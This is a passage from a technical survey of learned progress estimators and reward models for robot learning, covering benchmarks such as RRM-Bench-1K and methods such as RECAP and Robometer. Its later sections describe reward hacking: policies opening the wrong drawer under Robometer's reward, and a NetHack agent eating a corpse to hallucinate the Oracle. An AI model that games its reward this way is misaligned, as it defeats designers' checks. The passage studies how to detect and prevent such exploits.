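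Several choices made the physical tasks easier to explore. For the strawberry and can tasks, the arm could move only within a 20-centimetre cube. The researchers fixed the gripper's orientation for each task and allowed it only to open or close fully, because random commands tended to leave it half closed. Touching the strawberry at any moment counted as success. Random movement in such a small space could sometimes succeed, so a reward for success alone might have worked too. Each physical experiment had only one training run, compared with three in simulation.

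Schroeder and colleagues compared estimated with actual success to see why learners failed. With GPT-5 or Gemini, learners often earned high scores without doing the task. With SOLE-R1, failed learners usually had low scores, which means the reward gave them too little guidance but did not rate failure as success. This difference depended partly on training SOLE-R1 with simulated failures. When the group trained it only on expert videos and reversed versions of them, learners more often earned high scores for failed attempts.

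### Weighting and filtering recorded attempts

A progress estimate can improve a policy by filtering its training data, rather than by serving as a reward during practice. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected 60 attempts by a cloned policy on each of four physical tasks. Their estimator, trained on the time order of videos from 24 sources, scored up to ten frames from each attempt, and they averaged the three highest scores to rate the attempt. They duplicated high-scoring attempts in the training data, cut off medium-scoring ones soon after their peak score and discarded the rest. They then trained the policy on the resulting data by ordinary cloning.

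Each policy made 60 test attempts per task. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Task | Before | Selected by the original vision-language model | Selected by the trained progress estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 38 | 45 | 57 |
| Stack a can on a cube | 43 | 32 | 55 |
| Open a drawer | 47 | 18 | 62 |
| Pull a tissue from a box | 8 | 95 | 88 |

Poor selection made two of the policies worse, so the quality of the scores mattered. On the tissue task, the untrained scorer did slightly better than the trained one. The comparison doesn't include cloning all 60 attempts equally or cloning only those a person marked as successful, so it cannot show whether detailed progress scores were better than a simple success label.

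Filtering can also remove data that a policy needs. When Huang and colleagues used RynnValue to remove low-scoring segments from a combined dataset, average success over their four tasks rose from 35 to 42.5 per cent, but success on the drawer task fell from 40 per cent to zero. They suspect that the filter removed useful segments because the cameras did not show how securely the gripper held the box or whether it lined up with the drawer.

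RynnValue can also help a trained policy choose its actions. At each decision, the policy proposed four short action sequences and predicted images of their results. RynnValue scored the four, and the robot carried out the one with the most predicted progress. Average success on two tasks rose from 67.5 to 80 per cent without further training.

### Expected return for the current policy

Demonstrated progress indicates how close a competent person would be to finishing from a given state, not how likely the current robot is to finish. Suppose a robot arm holds a ball over a basket, and demonstrators always finish from there in 5 steps. If the robot drops the ball half the time, and each drop adds 60 steps, its expected time to finish is 5 + 0.5 × 60 = 35 steps. An estimator trained only on the demonstrations would still predict 5 steps.

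Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, use a value function that can account for this difference. Their method, RECAP, repeats three steps:

1. The robot attempts the task. A person records whether it succeeded and may take over to correct mistakes.
2. A network learns to predict the return from each moment to the end of the attempt, using the demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and the corrections.
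3. The program calculates whether each action led to a better result than the network expected, and trains the policy with that information.

The difference between the result and the expectation is called the advantage. Over N steps it is

$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t).$$

Suppose the reward is −1 per step and the value function predicts a return of −40. If the prediction ten steps later is −25, the advantage is −10 − 25 + 40 = 5, so the robot is five steps ahead of its usual pace. If the prediction is −35, the advantage is −5.

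RECAP uses the advantage to label each action as better or worse and gives the label to the policy as an extra input. The policy trains on all the recorded actions, and the robot then runs with the label set to "better". Amin and colleagues prefer this to weighting because weighting gives much of the data little or no influence. The label also lets the policy learn from poor actions without treating them as examples to copy.

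At first the value function learns only from human demonstrations, so it resembles an estimate of the demonstrators' progress. As the robot adds its own attempts, the value function comes to reflect both the demonstrators' results and the robot's. It therefore needs retraining as the policy changes, while a progress estimator can stay fixed.

RECAP more than doubled the rate at which robots completed some of the hardest tasks and cut failures by about half. In one trial, a robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours. These results are evidence for learning from a robot's own successes and failures, as judged by a person. They are not evidence that time order can substitute for a stated goal. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts the method to humanoid robots in shops. As in RECAP, the value function only labels training data and is not used when the robot acts.

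### Which comparisons isolate the estimator

A higher success rate after practice can come from the progress estimate, but also from a good starting policy, the learning algorithm or the person who keeps resetting the scene. To isolate the estimate's effect, researchers have to keep everything else the same and replace the progress reward with a success-only or hand-written one. The table shows which of the main results for progress estimators include this comparison.

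| Study | Policy before training with the estimate | Human help | Control reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghasemipour and colleagues | Cloned | Occasional resets | None |
| Tan and colleagues | Trained on demonstrations | Corrections during practice | Success only |
| Huang and colleagues | Cloned or trained on recordings | Resets and success labels | Success only |
| Schroeder and colleagues | Random | Resets | None for learning from scratch |
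| Wu, Yuan and colleagues | Cloned | Not stated | Simulator's own reward, in simulation only |

As a control, Tan and colleagues ran the same algorithm with a success-only reward. On the eight physical tasks, it reached 68 per cent success, compared with 95 per cent with the progress estimate. In simulation, the final rates were almost equal, at 80 and 81 per cent, but the progress estimate cut the attempts needed to get close to them from 560 to 395. The estimate may therefore mainly reduce the practice needed. If so, the gap on the physical robots might have narrowed with more training time.

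In a related comparison, Schroeder and colleagues tried to steer a trained policy towards one of several possible goals in a cluttered simulated scene. A success-only reward failed completely, while SOLE-R1 raised the success rate from 2 per cent to a median of 12 per cent. Dense guidance helped here, where the policy rarely succeeded by chance, but most attempts still failed.

Wu, Yuan and colleagues compared their estimate with the simulator's own reward, which uses information that a camera doesn't provide. Practice raised the success rate from 55.6 per cent to 58.9 per cent with the estimate and to 60.7 per cent with the simulator's reward. They trained one policy with each reward, and repeated evaluations of the same policy varied by 2 to 3 points. The gain from practice was small with either reward, and the experiment had little power to show how much a better estimate would help.

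## Testing progress estimators on recorded successes and failures

Testers can run a progress estimator on recordings of finished attempts and compare its output with what happened in them. This is faster than training a robot with the estimator, which takes hours of practice and gives a result that depends on more than the estimator. Testers can also use the same recordings for every estimator, but the result depends on which recordings they choose and what they count as a correct answer.

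### Value-order correlation

A widely used score is value-order correlation, which Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*. It is the rank correlation between an estimator's outputs for the frames of a video and the order in which those frames occurred. For n frames with no tied estimates,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

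where d_i is the difference between frame i's place in time and its place when the frames are sorted by estimate. The result is 1 if the two orders agree and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Five frames with estimates of 0, 20, 50, 40 and 90 per cent have one neighbouring pair the wrong way round, which gives 0.9. Some later papers use the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between estimate and time, which also penalises uneven steps.

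Testers usually compute the score on successful recordings, where progress should rise with time. A program that ignores the video and outputs the elapsed time gets a perfect 1, because the test compares time with itself. An accurate estimator can score lower. In recording C of the ball-and-basket example, the arm drops the ball and picks it up again. At steps 3, 5, 7, 8, 10 and 15, the true progress is 0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.3, 0.5 and 1. An estimator that output these numbers would score 0.62.

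OpenGVL's *Task Completion Leaderboard* ranks vision-language models by this correlation. It includes two hidden tasks so that models can't have trained on them, but every recording of these tasks ends in success. An estimator that only tracked elapsed time would rank first on both.

The correlation is more informative when the estimator stays the same and the recordings vary. Ma, Hejna and colleagues reasoned that a good estimator should give a low correlation on clumsy or failed attempts, which don't show steady progress. Their estimator averaged 0.74 on RT-1, a collection of robot recordings made by human operators, and −0.85 on RoboNet, where robots mostly made scripted or random movements. But it averaged −0.01 on DROID, a large collection of household tasks. In many of the low-scoring DROID recordings they inspected, the camera missed the robot's motion or something blocked the view,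 so a low correlation doesn't always indicate a bad attempt.

### Shuffled frames

Ma, Hejna and colleagues' estimator, GVL (Generative Value Learning), needs no training on robot data. GVL prompts a ready-made vision-language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, with 30 frames of a video and a description of the task, and the model estimates what percentage of the task is complete in each frame. When the frames were in order, the model tended to produce steadily rising percentages whatever the video showed.

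To fix this, the group shuffled the frames so that the model had to judge each one by its content. They also told the model which frame came first, because many videos are plausible in reverse. Without knowing the first frame, for example, the model couldn't tell a video of a drawer opening from one of a drawer closing.

Shuffling the frames made successes and failures easier to tell apart. The correlations had about the same distribution for both when the frames were in order, but after shuffling they were mostly high for successes and spread evenly over the whole range for failures. The group therefore classified any recording with a correlation of at least 0.5 as a success. On simulated two-armed tasks where about half the attempts succeeded, this test was right 71 per cent of the time, or 75 per cent when the prompt included one solved example. When asked directly whether the robot had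 succeeded, the same model was right 62 per cent of the time.

Ma, Hejna and colleagues also found some evidence that the correlation predicts whether an estimate is useful. They cloned demonstrations of seven tasks on a real robot, giving more weight to actions that raised the estimate. On the two tasks with an average correlation below 0.2, weighting reduced successes from 6 to 4 and from 7 to 4.67 out of ten. On the other five, weighting helped or made no difference. With ten trials per task, most of these differences could be due to chance.

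Shuffling the frames solves only part of the problem. As with reversed clips, a visible clock would still reveal the order. The group acknowledges that wiping and stirring produce similar-looking frames repeatedly, so these frames have no single correct order. Some failures also have a clear order. If a robot carries a ball smoothly to the wrong basket, the frames are as easy to sort as those of a success.

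### Comparing one attempt with another

An estimator trained only on successful demonstrations learns to order the frames within each recording. Every recording ends with the same top label, so the training data include no endings that deserve different scores. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) adds this contrast by training an estimator to compare attempts, including failed ones.

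Robometer starts from a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. It takes an instruction and one or two videos, and has three outputs:

- Progress: for each frame of the first video, a probability for each of ten levels between 0 and 1. The average is the estimate.
- Success: for each frame of the first video, the probability that the task is complete.
- Preference: the probability that the first video carries out the instruction better than the second.

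Training minimises the sum of three losses, one per output. The preference loss is −log P, where P is the probability the model gives to the better video. The group built the comparisons from more than a million recordings of robots and people, without asking anyone to judge the pairs. Some comparisons pair a success with a failure at the same task, or a more complete attempt with a less complete one. Others pair a video that matches the instruction with one of a different task, or a clip that runs forwards with a rewound version. The group cut every video to eight frames so that the model could not use length to identify the better one.

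Recordings that are hard to label frame by frame are still useful for comparison, because a failure only has to rank below something better, as with ReTVL's marked retries. Failed recordings mostly receive no progress labels, so they affect the progress output indirectly, through the network layers that all three outputs share.

To measure the effect, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained versions with and without comparisons and tested them on new recordings from three universities. They used Kendall's τ to measure how well an estimator's final scores rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. It is the share of pairs of attempts ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order, and tied pairs count toward neither.

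| Training | Correlation with time | Ranking of attempts (τ) | Average final score of successes minus failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The ranking score doubled while the correlation with time barely changed, so the correlation alone would not have shown the improvement. Much of the gain came from comparing tasks and from rewound clips, before the group added any failed attempts. The longer version of the paper, *Robometer* (2026), reports that leaving out the rewound clips hurt performance more than leaving out any other kind of pair.

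Giving the network both videos at once also helped. When it scored each video separately and the training loss compared the scores, as in the Bradley–Terry model, τ was only 0.33.

Robometer was better at recognising the task than at judging the quality of an attempt. Its preference output was correct for 97.6 per cent of pairs that showed different tasks and 82.5 per cent of pairs that showed attempts of different quality at the same task. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues add that it may miss rare kinds of failure and cannot detect a loose grip until the object visibly slips.

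### Separating progress from its usual signs

Robometer's ranking test uses only the final score. To also test estimates made during an attempt, Liang and colleagues built RRM-Bench-1K from 1,117 videos of trained policies attempting 52 tasks on five kinds of physical robot. The failures occurred naturally while the policies ran. The videos cover far fewer than 1,117 separate attempts, because many repeat an attempt from another camera or with a narrower instruction.

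The labels record which conditions of the task hold at each moment. For each task, the group listed what earns credit, such as each book on the shelf, and when that credit is lost. Annotators then marked completions, failed attempts and reversals in the videos, and a program turned these marks into a score over time. In one recording, a robot puts a book on a shelf and later sweeps both the book and the shelf off the table. The score falls to 0, whereas a count of completed actions would have stayed at 0.25. The score falls at least once in over half of the attempts.

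Four groups of videos separate real progress from the signs that usually accompany it. The table gives one recording from each group, and the paper plots the scores of nine estimators for each recording.

| Contrast | What happens | How estimators responded |
|---|---|---|
| Motion without effect | The robot goes through the motion of watering a plant, but no water reaches it | Six of nine kept or raised their scores |
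| Wrong object or destination | The robot releases a product into the wrong basket | Claude Opus 5.5 rose to full progress, and only one estimator ended near zero |
| Achievement later lost | The robot knocks over the shelf it has been filling | Five of nine fell to 0.05 or below, and two ended higher than before |
| Hidden outcome | The robot puts a bottle opener in a drawer, but the wrist camera shows only the drawer's front | Claude Opus 5.5 ended at 1.00 with the front camera and 0.04 with the wrist camera |

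In the last case, the task succeeded, but the wrist camera does not show enough to judge. The most accurate response would be to report that, whereas a score of 0.04 indicates failure.

### Good final scores, poor detection of setbacks

The group tested 27 evaluators. Nineteen were specialised reward models, including versions of Robo-Dopamine, RynnValue and SOLE-R1. Seven were general-purpose vision-language models, and one was a model that chooses among fixed answers.

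The best models' final scores usually identified the most complete attempt. In 28 tasks, the recorded attempts differed in how much of the task the robot completed. The attempt with the highest final score was the most complete one in 85 per cent of these tasks for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. The figure was 75 per cent for both the fixed-answer model, Jev 1.14, and Flora-Rewarder, a specialised model with 27 billion parameters. Choosing at random would have been right 44 per cent of the time.

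Final scores could also be used to filter out incomplete attempts. The 10 per cent of attempts that Robometer scored highest were all fully complete, compared with 47 per cent of a random selection. Of the 10 per cent scored highest by the estimator from *RoboReward* (2026), which grades an attempt from 1 to 5, 93 per cent were fully complete.

Some estimators were much easier to mislead than others. Liang and colleagues counted how often each gave false credit, meaning that a failed attempt received at least the median final score of completed attempts at the same task. On 34 failures involving ineffective motion or broken instructions, this rate was 3 per cent for Flora-Rewarder, 6 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol, 9 per cent for Robometer and 50 per cent for VLAC-Cut, an estimator from *HELP* that had trained on recordings of failures and recoveries.

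Estimators did much worse at noticing setbacks while an attempt was under way. The group sampled one frame per second and checked whether each estimate moved in the right direction whenever the true score changed. Only 1,702 of the 17,381 changes were falls, so a program that always answered "rising" would be right 90 per cent of the time. The group therefore scored falls separately. Precision is the share of predicted falls that were real, recall is the share of real falls that the estimator predicted, and the F1 score combines them:

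$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

With one camera, GPT-6.1 Sol achieved the highest F1, 0.37, when it received the whole video. Of the falls in progress it predicted, 74 per cent were real, but it detected only 24 per cent of all falls. When it received only two successive frames and had to predict which way progress had moved, it detected 36 per cent of falls, but only a third of the falls it predicted were real. The best specialised estimator, VLAC-Cut, had an F1 of 0.27.

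The next table compares results for single-camera videos. The general-purpose models received whole videos, and the correlation covers successful attempts only.

| Evaluator | Correlation with time | Ranking of attempts (τ) | F1 for falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.646 | 0.354 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.915 | 0.572 | 0.252 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.366 |
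| Robometer | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.214 |
| RoboReward | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.072 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 0.261 | 0.272 |
| SOLE-R1 | 0.683 | 0.196 | 0.225 |
| RynnValue (8 billion parameters) | 0.522 | 0.390 | 0.236 |

The clock scores higher than every evaluator on correlation but zero on the other two measures. Among the specialised estimators, correlation with time did not reliably indicate how well an estimator detected falls in progress. In 52 of the 153 pairs, the estimator with the higher correlation had the lower F1. An earlier, smaller test by Qin and colleagues on marked retries had suggested the same.

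The results also cast doubt on whether newer models still need shuffled frames. Gemini 3.8 Flash had an F1 of 0.24 for falls with GVL's shuffled prompt, and 0.31 with the frames in order and an instruction not to assume steady progress. Both the wording and the order changed, so the comparison does not show which made the difference.

### Which setbacks estimators miss

About half of the falls in progress in RRM-Bench-1K came at the end of a failed attempt at a step, and another 41 per cent followed a drop or a failed release. General-purpose models detected drops far more often than random guessing would. They did much worse on the 54 falls that followed a placement in the wrong destination. Models that compared two frames detected between 4 and 35 per cent of these, and models that received the whole video detected at most 6 per cent. A dropped object looks like a setback in any task, but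 a model has to check the destination against the instruction to recognise a wrong placement.

Robometer detected 55 per cent of the drops in progress in which the robot lost something it had already achieved, while RoboReward detected none. There were only 66 such drops, from seven attempts, so a few unusual recordings could account for much of the difference.

Hiding the outcome made nearly every estimator less accurate. Liang and colleagues also tested 22 videos that showed nothing of the task. When comparing two frames at a time, six of the seven general-purpose models still reported progress in 55 to 99 per cent of cases. They conclude that no evaluator they tested could report insufficient evidence. For the general-purpose models, this is partly because the prompt allowed only +1 or −1 as an answer. When the same models received the whole video, they gave nearly constant scores. That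 is reasonable when the video shows nothing relevant, but the test counted it as an error because the hidden task was advancing.

Extra cameras can capture some of what a single view misses. On 205 clips with three synchronised cameras, GPT-6.1 Sol's F1 for falls rose from 0.35 to 0.51 when it compared frames using all three views instead of only the main one. Robo-Dopamine and SOLE-R1, which have separate inputs for different cameras, also improved, but Flora-Rewarder, which received the views tiled into one picture, did not.

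### Ranking attempts and rewarding steps

Choosing the best of several finished attempts requires only that their final scores be in the right order. An estimator can miss every drop in progress during the attempts and still rank them correctly. RoboReward is the clearest example, since it was among the best at filtering attempts but the worst specialised estimator at detecting drops in progress. Its five grades are so coarse that its output stayed the same through 73 per cent of the changes in task state. A learner rewarded for each change in that output would receive no feedback on most changes in task state.

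Rewarding each step also penalises the learner when the estimator wrongly predicts a fall in progress. The median specialised estimator did this in about a quarter of the cases where the task was advancing, so a learner would lose reward for many useful movements. When the reward is the change in the estimate, a brief false dip mostly cancels out, but an error that persists does not. If the estimate stays high after the ball goes into the wrong basket, the learner keeps the reward for putting it there. F1 counts a one-second error and a lasting one equally, although the lasting one does more harm to training.

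Some evidence suggests that an estimator's accuracy on recordings predicts how useful it will be in training. *RoboReward* tested 22 models on a new benchmark of graded attempts, with labels checked by people. Its own 8-billion-parameter estimator did best, and the paper reports that more accurate grades led to better reinforcement learning in simulation and on a real robot. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues found a similar pattern on two simulated tasks, where a policy learned faster with the version of Robometer trained on comparisons and failures than with the versions trained without them. Both results concern judgements of whole attempts, and neither shows how accurate an estimator must be at each step.

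Other benchmarks test narrower abilities. Liang and colleagues list one with 800 recordings of hesitation and retries, one that rewords the instruction to see whether the score changes, and one that tests whether a model can identify questions it cannot answer. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues note that differences in evaluation make it hard to compare methods or tell what their results validate.

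### What fixed recordings cannot show

Recordings contain only situations that some policy reached while trying to do the task. A learner trained to raise an estimator's output can reach situations that aren't in the recordings. An error that affects one recorded attempt in a thousand would barely change a benchmark result, even if a learner could exploit it in every attempt.

Tests on fixed recordings also don't show whether an accurate estimate would help a particular learner. RRM-Bench-1K's direction test checks whether an estimate rises or falls, not by how much. An estimator could get every direction right but raise its output so little during a difficult grasp that the reward would hardly affect a learner early in training.

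If the estimate is meant to predict the current policy's return, how much it should change after a drop also depends on how often that policy recovers, which a video of the drop does not show.

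## What happens when a learner optimises a flawed progress estimate

A learner that optimises a progress estimate repeats whatever scored well, so even a rare error can become common. Suppose a robot tries to put a ball in a basket and fails every time, and in one attempt out of a thousand it presses the ball against the outside of the basket. The estimator gives that attempt a score of 1 and all the others 0.1. Before training, the estimator is wrong about 0.1 per cent of attempts.

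Training algorithms usually limit how far a policy may move from its starting point. If the limit is a penalty on KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, the best new policy is

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta},$$

where π₀(τ) is the probability that the starting policy produces attempt τ, r(τ) is the attempt's score and β is the weight of the penalty. With β = 1, the pressed ball becomes slightly more common, at 0.25 per cent of attempts. With β = 0.1, it makes up 89 per cent. The estimator is the same in both cases, but stronger optimisation has turned a rare error into the robot's usual behaviour.

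This is reward hacking, in which the learner raises the measured reward without doing what the designers wanted the reward to measure. It requires only a search that favours high scores and an estimator that gives some of them by mistake, so the learner need not intend to cheat.

### Three sources of error

Some mistakes occur in unfamiliar states, such as the one with the ball pressed against the outside of the basket. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with a learned simulator. Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to play the video game *Doom* inside a neural network that predicted what the game would do next. The agent found ways of moving that stopped monsters from shooting fireballs in the simulation but would not have worked in the real game.

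An estimator can also rely on a cue that accompanies progress without causing it. NetHack's turn counter is one example, and the arm exploited another when it swept the basketball away and moved its empty gripper to the basket. More demonstrations of the same kind do not fix this, because the cue predicts progress in those too.

The demonstrations may also leave the goal ambiguous. If the ball always goes into a red basket on the left, the recordings fit "the red basket" and "the left basket" equally well. An estimator that learned either rule would make no mistakes on similar recordings, but the rules pick out different baskets when the red one is on the right. A larger network cannot resolve this ambiguity, so someone has to supply the missing information.

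### Opening the wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, deliberately optimised robot policies against fixed reward models. They checked what the policies had learned using the simulator's records, which the reward models did not receive. In the main task, an arm had to open the middle drawer by at least 54 millimetres while the upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the arm failed at the task but opened the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further.

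The starting policy, a diffusion policy not trained on any learned reward, succeeded in 17.2 per cent of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 per cent. The group trained it with PPO for 40 rounds of 126 attempts, then tested it from 512 fixed starting conditions.

In the main runs, the reward was the probability of task completion that Robometer estimated at the end of the attempt. Because this output is separate from Robometer's progress estimate, the group also used the training recipe published by Robometer's developers. In that recipe, the reward at every step is the progress estimate minus a fixed penalty, and the attempt ends once the success probability exceeds 0.6. Other runs used the estimator from *RoboReward*. As a control, the group rewarded the policy with the simulator's own measure of task completion. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

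| Reward | Training runs | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's recipe, with progress | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's completion measure | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Each figure is uncertain by about 3 to 5 points either way, so chance could explain the small rise in wrong-object failures under the completion measure, but not the other differences. Those come from the reward, because the task, starting policy and algorithm were the same throughout.

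Adding progress to the reward did not help. In a separate set of attempts, the recipe's stopping rule triggered in 89 per cent of wrong-object failures but only 73 per cent of successes, so it often ended an attempt as though it were complete when the arm had opened the wrong drawer.

The behaviour also appeared on a physical arm. Luo and colleagues ran the starting policy for 120 trials and three trained policies per reward for 40 trials each, without further training. The wrong-object rate was 8.3 per cent for the starting policy, 24.2 per cent after training on Robometer's score and 10.0 per cent after training on the completion measure. Success rose from 10.8 per cent to 17.5 per cent with Robometer's score and 20.0 per cent with the completion measure.

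The instruction named the middle drawer, so the goal was clear. Robometer's scores reflected that the task was to open a drawer, but did not reliably depend on which drawer the instruction named. When the group changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one.

### Why the usual checks passed

Before using a reward model, engineers commonly check that it distinguishes successes from failures. During training, they check that the success rate is rising. Robometer would have passed both checks on the drawer task.

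To measure accuracy, the group used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Robometer's result on the starting policy's attempts was 0.850, where 0.5 is guessing. But against wrong-object failures alone it was 0.539, barely better than a coin toss. The overall figure is a weighted average:

$$A = \lambda A_{\text{wrong object}} + (1-\lambda) A_{\text{other failures}}.$$

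Here λ is the share of failures that involved the wrong object, 72 out of 424, or 0.17. The other 352 failures mostly involved little progress and were easy to recognise, with an AUROC of 0.914. They account for most of the weighted average, which is 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.85.

The same easy failures explain why success kept rising. Robometer's mean score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 over all attempts. Under weak optimisation, the formula for the best new policy implies that an outcome becomes more common if its mean score is above the overall mean:

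$$\frac{\partial \log p_\beta(c)}{\partial (1/\beta)} \to \mathbb{E}[r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}[r] \quad\text{as } \beta \to \infty,$$

where p(c) is the probability of outcome c. Successes and wrong-object failures both meet this condition, so both replace attempts that achieved little. Robometer does not have to prefer the wrong drawer for this to happen.

Luo and colleagues also tracked how outcomes changed in five runs that began with another policy, which had already trained on learned rewards. They compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training. Across the five runs, 302 low-progress failures became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures, while only 45 successes became wrong-object failures.

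Stronger optimisation can produce the more familiar pattern of falling success. In another test, learners could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences for the diffusion policy. With one algorithm, the learner settled on the highest-scoring sequences, wrong-object failures came to dominate, and success declined. Monitoring success would have revealed this problem, but not the one in the main experiment.

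### Predicting which errors will spread

The rule about mean scores needs only attempts by the starting policy, so it can give a warning before training. Luo and colleagues tested it on a second task, which was to place a bright red cube on a wooden block with a decoy cube nearby. Because the starting policy chose a cube by its position, correct and incorrect stacks were direct alternatives, and the relevant comparison was between their scores.

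In one arrangement, the progress estimate averaged 0.67 for stacks that wrongly included a nearly identical red decoy and 0.55 for correct stacks. The group predicted that training would make this error more common, and it rose from 20 to 69 per cent of attempts. The group predicted no increase in errors for two other arrangements, where the errors disappeared and success reached 88 and 84 per cent.

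The rule's predictions were correct in all nine of the group's studies with full policy training, and the group made seven of them in advance. The check took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. But someone has to think of the failure and label it first. An evaluator who had not considered the upper drawer would have grouped those attempts with all the other failures.

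### Rewards for careless and unsafe behaviour

A person may also reject an attempt that reaches the right object. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared progress estimates with people's judgements of real robot attempts. They tested ReWiND, Robo-Dopamine and GVL, this time with GPT-5 as GVL's vision-language model. The videos came from RoboArena, where evaluators choose tasks, run several policies without knowing which is which, and score each attempt from 0 to 100.

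Tian and colleagues tested three estimators on every pair of attempts at the same task that had different human scores, checking whether the attempt with the higher human score also received the higher total reward. It did in 72 to 77 per cent of pairs for picking up and placing objects, but in only 52 to 62 per cent for tasks involving tools, such as wiping a whiteboard, where chance would give 50 per cent.

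In the group's own laboratory, a robot had to lift a lid with two hands and set it down without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three estimators still gave high rewards. In another video, a robot spilled nuts while pouring them onto a plate, and the rewards from GVL and ReWiND kept rising. *RoboReward* gives an example of superficial success in which Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general robotics model, gave full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where the toy belonged.

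Time-order labels help explain these errors. A frame halfway through a demonstration gets the same label no matter how gently the robot handles the objects, and careful demonstrations contain few collisions, so an estimator has few examples from which to learn that collisions matter. Tian and colleagues identified errors that a learner could exploit, but they only scored existing videos and did not train policies on the results. Luo and colleagues measured what happened when a learner exploited such errors.

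### A hallucinated Oracle

The NetHack agent in *Motif* exploited an error in the program that decided whether it had found the Oracle, rather than its progress reward. Finding her earned the agent 50 points in addition to that reward. The progress reward came from a language model's preferences between game messages, so this was not imitation from demonstrations.

The agent succeeded in about 30 per cent of games while almost never leaving the first dungeon level. It survived for thousands of steps until it met a yellow mould, killed it and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations. It then found another monster and did not attack it. While the character hallucinates, monsters change their appearance, and sooner or later one might look like the Oracle. The program checked only the appearance of neighbouring characters, so it counted this as a success.

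The agent did not learn this trick when trained on the Oracle reward alone. With the language model's reward added, it learned to stay alive and fight well enough to exploit the faulty check. *Motif* calls this "misalignment by composition", because two rewards that seemed harmless separately produced the behaviour together. Dharna and colleagues put the success rate at 40 per cent and say that earlier algorithms had not found the loophole.

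Rewording the prompt while keeping a similar meaning changed the language model's preferences, and the resulting agent went down through the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. In a corrected version of the task, where success during hallucinations did not count, the original method succeeded less often but still performed well. A designer who adds a success check to a progress reward should therefore expect a capable learner to find errors in the check as well as in the reward.

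### Lowering estimates during practice

Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PROGRESSOR*, address errors in unfamiliar states by continuing to train the estimator while the learner practises. Their network receives three images: an initial one at step i, a current one at step j and a goal at step g. The label is the fraction of the way from the initial image to the goal,

$$y = \frac{j-i}{g-i}.$$

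The network does not output a single number. It predicts a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and training brings this close to a narrow distribution centred on y. Similar images with different labels produce a wider prediction. The reward is

$$r = \mu - 0.4\,H, \qquad H = \tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi e\,\sigma^2),$$

where the entropy H grows with the spread. Doubling σ costs 0.28, more than a quarter of the distance from start to goal, so a learner may prefer a confident estimate of 0.5 to an uncertain one of 0.7. The spread mainly reflects ambiguity in the demonstrations, however. The network has no training examples that teach it to widen its prediction for an unfamiliar image.

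The group added a step called push-back to handle unfamiliar images. After the learner practises, the network trains on the learner's images with a target of 0.9 times its current estimate. It also keeps training on the demonstrations with their original labels, which pulls the estimates for demonstrated states back up. If only the learner visits a state, an estimate of 0.8 there falls to 0.72 after one full update, 0.65 after two and 0.28 after ten.

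If training includes n of the learner's images of a state for every demonstrated one, the two pulls balance at

$$\mu = \frac{y}{1 + 0.1\,n}.$$

This follows from the loss if all the images have equal weight. With equal numbers of demonstration and learner images, the estimate keeps 91 per cent of its original value, whereas Lee and colleagues' zero labels would halve it. Push-back therefore lowers the estimate less than zero labels do when a learner has begun to act like the demonstrator. But the objection to zero labels also applies to push-back, because the estimate for a useful new shortcut still falls towards zero.

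Ayalew and colleagues tested the method on six Meta-World tasks, with 100 demonstrations per task, five training runs and no reward from the environment. It did better than three other learned rewards on most tasks. On opening a drawer and hammering, it overtook their results within the first 150,000 of 1.5 million training steps. Push-back helped most with hammering and opening a door. Without it, the method still did better than the other rewards on opening a drawer and reaching for a position.

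On the reaching task, the true reward later declined, and it declined more with push-back than without. The group suspects that push-back penalised a learner that was already behaving like the demonstrator. The balance formula suggests how this could happen. A learner that reaches the target quickly and stays there produces far more images of the finished state than the demonstrations contain. If it produced ten times as many, the estimate for those images would fall by half.

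In the physical experiments, Ayalew and colleagues trained the estimator on kitchen videos of people and used it, without push-back, to weight robot recordings for cloning. Each of the four tasks had 20 successful and 20 failed recordings. The resulting policies succeeded more often than policies trained with equal weights or with weights from two other video models, including VIP. The estimates could therefore help sort good recordings from bad ones, but the robot never practised against them, so it had no opportunity to search for their errors.

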